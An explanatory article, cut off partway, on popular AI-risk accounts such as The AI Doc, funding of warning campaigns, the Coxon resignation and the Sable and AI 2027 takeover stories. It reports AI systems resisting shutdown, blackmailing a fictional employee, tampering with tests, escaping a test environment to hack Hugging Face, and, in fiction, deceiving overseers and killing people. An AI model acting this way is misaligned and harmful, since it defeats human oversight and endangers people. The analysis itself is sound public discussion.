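# Popular warnings about AI and human agency, and what they ask individuals to do

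## What are popular accounts of AI risk, and what do they say people could lose?

Popular accounts of AI risk are books, films, videos, posts, sermons and declarations that explain to people without technical training how artificial intelligence could harm them. "Popular" refers to the audience, so the author may be a film director or a professor of computer science. Some accounts deal with a single harm, such as fraud or lost jobs. Many claim more broadly that advanced AI could take away people's say over their societies and their own lives.

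The worry is older than today's chatbots. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people interpret AI, cites an analysis of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage. The analysis found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for gains in fields such as healthcare. Several documentaries on the subject came out in early 2026. Liedtke (2026) wrote about two of them for the Associated Press and found existential fears and utopian visions in both.

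### Agency, autonomy, control and power

Human agency is the capacity of people, individually or together, to make choices that shape what happens to them. Autonomy is the narrower ability of one person to form their own judgements and act on them. Control over something is the ability to correct, restrain or stop it. Power is the ability to decide what happens to other people, whether or not they agree.

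People usually lose autonomy, control and power together, but they don't have to. Suppose a mother is choosing a secondary school for her son. She visits four, talks to teachers and ranks them. Nobody has manipulated her, and she has kept her autonomy. But the city assigns places with software it bought from a company, and the officials who used to do the job have left. When the software assigns her son to a school across town, nobody at city hall can explain the decision or overrule it. The city has lost control of its own admissions, and the company has gained power over thousands of families because it can change the formula whenever it likes, even though parents can still fill in the form freely. Suppose instead that officials can overrule the software, but the mother lets a chatbot rank the schools and can't say why she prefers the first to the second. The city then keeps control, but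 she has given up some autonomy.

The word "autonomy" adds confusion because engineers also use it for machines that run without supervision. Anthis and colleagues cite Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the human autonomy that drives technological harm. In the school example, people bought software that has no ambitions, and they let the expertise needed to overrule it gradually disappear.

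Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It goes further than artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. No system available at the end of 2026 is superintelligent, though the best ones fall much further short at some tasks than at others. Superintelligence matters in these accounts because people have always controlled machines partly by being smarter than them.

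Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The system need not be malicious or conscious. For example, developers who reward a program for passing tests may end up with one that tampers with the tests. In cases of misuse, by contrast, the system does something harmful because its user wants it to.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future options. The loss of options matters more for the subject of agency, because people could all survive, even comfortably, and never again be able to change course. Writers on AI often quote a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but two people who give the same number may have quite different catastrophes in mind.

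### Who does the telling

A non-expert teller is someone who has neither built AI systems nor done research on them. Some are lay tellers, such as filmmakers, clergy and politicians, who work in other fields and rely on what others tell them about AI. Others are translators, the campaigners, journalists and science video creators who follow the research closely and explain it for a living or for a cause. Some of these translators take money from advocacy groups. Experts also address the public directly, as when researchers and company heads write trade books or appear in documentaries. Their authority on AI research does not extend to every claim they make in public, particularly about law or politics.

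Many accounts mix the three, and claims pass between them. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary, Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture says that selling a sandwich to the public is more regulated than developing AI. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), reports the same line from Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns through the Future of Life Institute, and Senator Bernie Sanders. Someone who hears it from a senator has little way to tell whether it began as a research finding or a slogan.

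### *The AI Doc*, taken apart

The directors of *The AI Doc* are filmmakers, not AI experts. Daniel Roher won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and Charlie Tyrell made his name with stop-motion shorts. The push for the film came from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology and explains experts' warnings to the public. In the Center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the producer Daniel Kwan recalls that it contacted him and his partner Jonathan Wang soon after ChatGPT appeared. The Center's co-founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, appear in the film. Experts do most of the talking. The team put more than 40 people on camera, and another producer, Ted Tremper, held background interviews with over a hundred.

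Roher connects all this through a personal story. His wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, is pregnant, and he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Kwan explains that a film about nuclear war has one obvious disaster to show, while AI touches so much that "you could make a million movies", so this one needed a single thread. Tyrell told POV Magazine, in *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, that his child was born within a week of Roher's and that he had the same panics off camera.

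The speakers disagree about whether to have a child now. *Movie Review*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would not, that Dario Amodei of Anthropic advises people to do what they would have done anyway, and that nearly all the optimists think there has never been a better time. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) describes a sound between a laugh and a gasp at the premiere when OpenAI's Sam Altman answered, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March."

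The film begins with the case for alarm, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gives the central argument in lay terms. More power helps a system reach whatever goal it has, and it can't reach that goal if someone switches it off. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to gather power and resist being switched off, even if its only goal is to fetch coffee. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The system doesn't need to hate people to harm them, just as people who build a highway over an anthill have nothing against ants. Mowshowitz could not remember hearing the word "alignment", the field's name for this problem, in the film.

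Roher takes this home to Lindy, who tells him to find some hope. The next speakers, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the start-up Extropic, offer it by promising an end to disease and poverty. Their case, as Mowshowitz reports it, is almost entirely that technology has been good for people before and that people have always feared it. Mowshowitz's impatience with this is unsurprising, since he thinks extinction is a real danger. But Screen Daily (2026), whose reviewer has no such commitment, also called it "a facile sales pitch". There are better arguments for thinking the risk is small, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out, but nobody in the film makes them.

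A third group, including the linguist Emily Bender and the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, then discusses harms already under way, such as deepfakes, inequality, and the water and power that data centres consume. The film next turns to the race between companies. Harris describes a narrow path between two bad options, letting AI development go unchecked and shutting it down entirely. Finally, Roher interviews three of the companies' leaders, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never came. According to Tremper, none of the three reassures Roher.

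Wang says that this order (it's bad, it's good, it's both, so now what?) follows the filmmakers' own experience. It also affects how viewers weigh the risks, since anyone who has just spent half an hour on extinction will probably see deepfakes as a smaller matter. The four positions are close to four narratives that Gilardi and colleagues proposed for AI news, which Anthis and colleagues list as existential risk, effective accelerationism (the wish to speed AI up), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Roher ends up in the last of these. He told Toronto Life, in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, that an "apocaloptimist" refuses to choose between AI ending the world and AI saving it. He also said that people may not control technology, but they have agency because they have a say in how it shapes their lives. The mother with the school form has a say too, but how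 much it matters depends on whether anyone at city hall can still act on it.

The film's call to action comes after a false ending. Mowshowitz summarises it as calling one's member of Congress and seeking an international treaty. A code on the screen leads to a website. On its own page for viewers, *The AI Doc*, the Center for Humane Technology invites them to read its policy "roadmap" and join what it calls the Human Movement. The seven principles there include liability for AI companies, internationally agreed limits, and a ban on designing AI to mimic humanity. The Center asked for less when the film reached Netflix in September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) proposes watching the film, sharing it with five people and hosting a screening.

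Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that the panel at a May screening turned from predictions of superintelligence to discuss how society builds and regulates AI, and who benefits. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Roher said in October that he was "really scared" and struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned.

### What reviewers made of it

Most critics liked the film. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, most liked that Roher wanted to start a conversation more than to draw conclusions. The review's strongest criticism was of the film's thin treatment of class and wealth, including the question of who would get digital tutors and doctors. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes the film's audience as people who use ChatGPT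 now and then and don't know why it is controversial. It adds that people who follow the subject would learn little and that Gebru deserved more time. In The Nerds of Color's *The AI Doc*, a data scientist gave the film an A+ but conceded that not everything in it was factually correct.

The harsher reviews criticize Roher for what he leaves unchallenged. Screen Daily called the film "toothless" and said it lacked the tough questions of *Navalny*. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) objected that the film doesn't examine the chief executives' enormous financial stake, that the fatherhood story makes the whole film about one man's anxieties, and that it draws the generic moral that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best. The point about fatherhood seems partly right, because the film is about whether societies can steer a technology, yet much of its drama is about whether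 Roher will feel better.

### The charge of false balance

Weiss-Blatt's review for the site Techdirt is the most detailed attack on the film. She accuses it of false balance, which she defines as presenting opposing views as equally valid when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. She objects that it features Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, alongside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also complains that viewers never learn what some of the speakers want done. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Leahy has argued for a twenty-year pause. The film presents Harris as standing between the two sides, though his Center took $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work on AI risk.

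Her best point is about the omissions, since it is hard to assess what an interviewee says without knowing what he is asking for. Her argument from credentials is weaker, because the film also interviews Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who shares much of the alarm. Her definition applies only if the evidence overwhelmingly favours one view, which she asserts more than she shows.

She also disputes three factual claims. Ladish says that an Anthropic model which blackmailed a fictional employee learned to do so on its own; she replies that researchers worked through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Both can be true, because researchers can keep reworking a scenario until a model does something nobody taught it, but viewers need to know both facts. She answers the sandwich line by citing Lina Khan, who said as head of the Federal Trade Commission that existing laws cover AI. Khan's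 statement rebuts the line as a claim about law in general, but not as a complaint that few rules apply to building a model before its release. She answers the journalist Karen Hao's warning about drinking water by noting that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while the golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison puts the warning in proportion, though a county total cannot show whether a particular town will run short.

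The producers had explained their approach before her review appeared. Wang said they kept asking how to give the counterpoint, and Tremper had asked his interviewees how a film about AI could go wrong. Mowshowitz, who does not mention her, defends the film's balance on different grounds. He notes that Verdon found it pretty balanced and that a member of Yudkowsky's institute highly recommended it, and he argues that if the optimists seem to have no arguments, it is because they brought none. Approval from both camps is good evidence that Roher quoted people fairly, but it is little evidence that what they told him is true, and both may be content partly because he challenged neither. Weiss-Blatt, replying to a reader in the comments, granted that the film gives the optimists room but said its ending recruits activists for one side.

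One of the film's interviewees makes nearly the opposite criticism. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) argue that people who predict doom and people who promote AI have the same starting point, since both take enormously powerful AI for granted. In their view, a film that alternates between the two leaves out the main question, which is whether the companies' claims are true.

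### Three threats

*The AI Doc* and most accounts like it describe three losses. In the first, machines take control, and people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, leaving them as powerless against AI as ants are against people. In the second, a few people or institutions take power through their command of AI. Roher went to see the chief executives, which presupposes that this has partly happened, and the preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes power gathering in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". In the third, individuals lose their judgement, through manipulation or by relying on AI until their skills fade, which researchers call enfeeblement. Kwan had this third loss in mind when he told Tremper that social media competed for attention and AI would compete for intimacy.

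Popular accounts often don't distinguish between the three risks, so they obscure how a remedy for one can make another worse. Keeping the most capable systems inside a few guarded laboratories would make a misaligned one easier to stop, but it would also give great power to those laboratories or to whichever government guards them. Giving everybody the same systems would spread that power out, but then nobody could recall them.

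## Who makes and pays for these accounts, and who gains from them?

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared advanced AI paid mainly to persuade experts and officials. They gave hundreds of millions of dollars to organisations that pressed leading institutions to treat human extinction as a real possibility, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. People who came through these organisations found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

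*The AI Doc* is part of a more recent effort to reach everyone else. Advocacy groups now sponsor videos and train people who already have followers. The publisher of the news site Transformer runs a fellowship that trains journalists and funds them to work in major newsrooms.

### Buying an audience

Viewing figures from ControlAI, a British nonprofit, explain the change. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Those viewers had come for SciShow, whose creator, Hank Green, doesn't share ControlAI's fear. He told the Post that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously and wants his audience to hear a range of them.

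The Future of Life Institute funds creators through what it calls a digital media accelerator. It has supported 30 projects since 2025, and its application form mentions a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they post must be about AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe. In spring 2026, the Post met about a dozen fellows, including former climate activists and a woman who used to post about novels. Another fellow, Janet Oganah, makes videos about AI and work. Her audience is about 70% women, many of them in Africa and its diaspora, so she might reach people who would never watch a panel on superintelligence.

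Even without pressure from donors, creators have reasons to choose the frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI safety, told the Berkeley audience that his video about a chatbot's blackmail threat had flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and that it then drew 10 million views.

In July 2026 a second Berkeley programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, set looser rules on content than the first but required more output. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, who lived rent-free for a month in a converted hotel. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The videos could be about anything, provided they were neither "neglectfully misinformed" nor needlessly cruel. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the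 cost. One organiser, an institute employee who goes by keltan, hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising. He also wanted lasting contacts with creators who might become famous, so that "if we ever need to call on them, then we can".

Most of the fellows didn't go viral. The most viewed video on the programme's feed was a sketch about a woman who has texted her ex-boyfriend. A video about AI by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver got more than 6 million views, but it debunked exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. Avalon Warren, a fashion creator with 1.3 million followers, posted about the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. The organisers counted this kind of post as a success because Warren had chosen the subject herself.

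The fellows were free to disagree with their hosts, but this had little effect on the message. Ronny Fernandez, who ran the bootcamp with the writer Aella, said he would encourage videos arguing against taking extinction seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one. Fernandez half expected this, since fellows who think their hosts are cool have a reason to agree with them. The hosts had also picked the fellows, and most of the fellows the reporter met had applied because of Aella.

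The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the scene a grift that ran on "unaccountable dark money". Others accused it of astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement. One fellow conceded that the programme fits the technical definition. Another replied that artists have always needed funding and that audiences still decide whom they like. That is a fair defence of the creators, but it doesn't help a viewer who doesn't know that an institute devoted to extinction risk helped pay for the video. Andreessen's complaint was also odd, because his own firm had finished running an eight-week course for content creators a couple of weeks earlier.

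### The campaign on the other side

Andreessen's firm also pays for political persuasion on a larger scale. It and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. The network supports politicians friendly to AI and opposes those it thinks hold the industry back (Fortune, 2025).

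Build American AI is an offshoot of this network. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at its launch that it would advertise for the industry's legislative agenda, especially federal rules in place of state ones. It is a nonprofit, so it doesn't have to name its donors. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's media fund would take more than forty years to spend that much at $100,000 a month.

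Supporters of the AI industry also pay influencers. In November 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, published Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles. Most of the articles favoured the industry, and some attacked "AI doomers". The investigator, Philip Dowdell, followed the shortened links in the influencers' posts. The links passed through a tracking address with a code for the influencer and the campaign before reaching the article, and many of the final addresses included the name of Urban Legend, a marketing firm. Wired had earlier reported that the firm pays creators per click or action.

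Dowdell counted at least two dozen campaigns on AI, and only three of the articles they promoted urged caution about it. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship. One disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, which connects the group to that one post. The link trail shows who handled the other campaigns, but not who paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

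Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, told the Post that funding for the two camps has polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now treat AI safety as a side to support or oppose, while AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

### One resignation

The most widely seen warning of 2026 came from outside these programmes, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing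 stunt".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon also argued that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

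Coxon's post gave ordinary readers nothing to do. He mainly urged other AI researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like and to "call for different conditions". CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he also thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might eventually be necessary, but he didn't say how anyone could bring one about. Other people on social media told readers to call their legislators. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had left her with no answer when a friend asked her what to do about the apocalypse. She also wanted documents, names and examples, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting".

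An interview he gave Axios the next day partly explains why he offered no such proof. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). His complaint was therefore largely about incentives. That is a reasonable warning, but it fits poorly with his flat statement that neither company was acting responsibly.

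Within days the post had more than 100 million views, and by September 10 it had over 150 million. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that it had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Earlier departures had far less reach. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 at 6.1 million views, although he was far more senior and his message was much the same. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million views in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

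Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports two qualifications that many retellings left out: Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, and he was worried about AI systems that help build ever more capable successors. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that commercial pressure is one reason they keep developing it. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

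Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan, who already had a bill on advanced models, wrote that Congress should "get off the sidelines", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The White House, however, wanted lighter regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had just won the G20's support for this approach, and that the president had deflected questions about safety by talking about beating China.

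### Why this post, and what its reach proves

Coxon's argument was not new, so most explanations focus on the public he was addressing. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026, Lichtenberg reports, at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete picture of AI out of control. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on ground that was damp then but had dried by September.

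There was also some planning. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects he asked advocacy groups to spread the word. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI risk, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert regards this as opportunistic media work rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved knew how widely the post would spread. He has no obvious reason to be generous to them, since he thinks human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing and believes the episode did harm.

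A belief can then spread through what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Somebody expresses the belief, other people hear it and find it more plausible because it comes to mind easily, and some of them repeat it. Each round makes the belief seem better supported, even if nobody has learned anything new about whether it is true.

This can happen even if everybody reasons sensibly, through a related process called an information cascade. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning, and each has a private piece of evidence that is right two times in three. The first two both believe it. The third has evidence against it, but she can tell that the first two had evidence for it, so she goes along with them. Everyone after her does the same, for the same reason. A thousand people can then believe the warning on the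 evidence of the first two, who will both be wrong one time in nine.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can learn almost nothing about whether Coxon is right from how many people saw his post. It had roughly a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, but the case for expecting extinction had not strengthened by anything like that much since February. Critics can't dismiss the claim just because it went viral, either.

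Some endorsements are informative because the person giving them has independent knowledge. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at Anthropic, so their replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim that people who build AI fear it, but much weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate about an event without precedent, and other serious researchers put the figure close to zero.

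### Did donors manufacture the fear?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in November 2025 that American distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the charge to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who accused *The AI Doc* of false balance. Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and attributed more than $1 billion of their funding to a few people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one". Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only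 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Donors do fund these warnings, and groups like ControlAI say openly that they want to change what the public thinks. But the public's fears generally differ from the donors' own, which suggests that donors didn't create them. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to relationships. Seismic has some interest in finding that the public needs more persuading, and its research came before Coxon's post. Still, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same point in reply to Sacks, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs.

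This evidence is weaker than it looks, because donors also pay for videos about jobs. The timing is harder for Sacks to explain. Most of the billion dollars went to research and to persuading elites, and Americans already distrusted AI in the poll he cited, before either Berkeley programme had much influence. Newspapers may have spread the donors' message earlier by reporting on experts the donors funded. His comparison with China can't settle this, because the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, as well as in how much effective altruists spend in each.

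Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, replied that it supports technological progress and funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Adelstein called the network more fragmented and "less sinister" than its critics suggest, and said that rich people's concern about a risk is no reason to dismiss it. He is right on the last point, because funding can't make a warning false, although it does affect which warnings people hear. Sacks is a venture capitalist who later started his own AI super PAC.

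### Does doom sell AI?

A second group of critics suspects the companies instead. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end civilisation. Such technology would also seem able to handle everyday tasks like answering email. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, doesn't accuse Coxon of lying. He thinks the danger can be real and talk of it can still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it.

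The science writer Ball is more concerned with power than with sales. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which leads journalists to assume that the people who make AI must know best how dangerous it is. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) also reports a suspicion that frightening talk encourages regulators to stand aside, because only these companies seem able to build AI responsibly. Technology leaders reply that they are simply warning people about what is coming.

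Ball's complaint about journalists seems fair, since knowing how to train models doesn't make someone an expert on how governments, armies or markets would respond to them. But the industry didn't invent the fear. At most, companies took it up and profited from it. Ball himself mentions Stephen Hawking's warnings and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and neither man was selling chatbots.

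People in the AI industry pay to dispel fear of AI, which suggests they don't think that fear is good for business. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Brockman and Andreessen put money into a network whose allies attack "doomers". Sam Altman also complained on television that the industry had done a "terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits.

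The suspicion fits Anthropic better than it fits the industry as a whole. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, and customers worried about AI may prefer to buy from a firm that shares their worry. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund many of the warnings, were also early investors in Anthropic, and the industry's super PACs say the rules these groups want would favour the company. Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Kokotajlo told the Post that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many of them are too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

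### Telling a warning from an advertisement

The day after Coxon's post, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar wrote that if the company was honest, the risk of extinction would appear in its S-1, the document in which a company describes itself to future shareholders. In its filing of October 26, Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

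Azhar called this the best test of whether the company was serious, but passing it is fairly weak evidence that it was. Omitting the risk of extinction would have been damning, because Anthropic would have been telling the public one thing and investors another. But the law requires companies to disclose risks, and a long list helps protect them if shareholders sue, so a company that privately thought extinction absurd might still include it on its lawyers' advice. Anthropic's founders also use the danger to promote the company. Their letter to investors says they started it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

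It is more informative to look at what a person loses by giving a warning. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. (Forlini writes that he gave up his shares, but he had not yet earned them.) He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if fear made AI companies look more valuable, but he accused OpenAI too, which someone promoting an investment would be unlikely to do. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is also hard to read as marketing, especially since it came a few weeks before a share sale.

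The most useful evidence of whether companies believe their own warnings would be private. Executives who plan for catastrophe in documents they never expect outsiders to read probably mean what they say. It would also help to know whether companies' warnings cluster around product launches and fundraising, and whether companies support rules that would burden them more than their rivals. The public evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release, which would bind his own company. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its safety policy. Dropping it doesn't prove that the company's fear is insincere, because someone who fears superintelligence may keep building it in the belief that a less careful company would otherwise build it first.

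Lambert is convinced that Coxon is sincere, but he describes the staff of the leading AI companies, and Anthropic's in particular, as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. Many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about how fast it would improve. He thinks this record has made them too confident that AI will next improve itself until nobody can monitor it.

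## Could machines take control, and do experts argue it the same way?

Lambert doubts that AI will improve itself until nobody can monitor it. Two of the best-known popular accounts, both from 2025, depend on something like that happening. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. "AI 2027" is an online scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Both pairs of writers and forecasters know the research well, so their work is a fair test of how much telling the argument as a story changes it.

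### Two stories of a takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers set up an enormous collection of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them until the chatbot's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the numbers afterwards and tell what the system is aiming at. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception and enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They argue that a trained AI will likewise end up with aims that only loosely resemble what its makers rewarded. If it is also far cleverer than people, they say, it will rearrange the world to suit those aims, and people will die as a side effect.

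The middle of the book is a story about a fictional company, Galvanic, that lets its new model, Sable, work overnight on famous mathematics problems using a vast number of chips. Sable works out that it could achieve more free of the company. It copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money and recruits human helpers, then releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors, hoping for cures, give it more computers and robots until it no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that events would go this way. They compare the situation to a beginner playing chess against the best program, where a spectator can't predict the moves but knows who will win.

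"AI 2027", published in April 2025, was written by a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research. China steals a version, which makes US officials reluctant to slow down. During 2027, AI takes over most of OpenBrain's research, and the staff find signs that the newest system has been deceiving them. A committee must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

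In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The system designs a successor that serves the system's own aims, and officials come to depend on the successor's advice. Robot factories spread and poverty ends. American and Chinese systems then agree on a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which people trust to keep the peace. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because it finds people to be an obstacle. In the other ending, the committee slows down and engineers rebuild their AI so they can follow its reasoning. Humanity survives, but a handful of executives and officials end up controlling superintelligence.

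The book presents its ending as certain but gives no date. The scenario leaves the ending open, and most of the mockery has been aimed at the dates it gives. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out in late November that 2027 was about six weeks away. He was right that the authors had called it the most likely year when they published, and he mentioned that their median estimates were somewhat later. But in the story, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and the killing comes about three years later. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes the authors' November 2026 update, in which they still predict that, on the current path, an AI able to do the work of a laboratory's research staff will arrive some time in 2027.

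### The argument without the story

Researchers who fear a takeover usually rely on four premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

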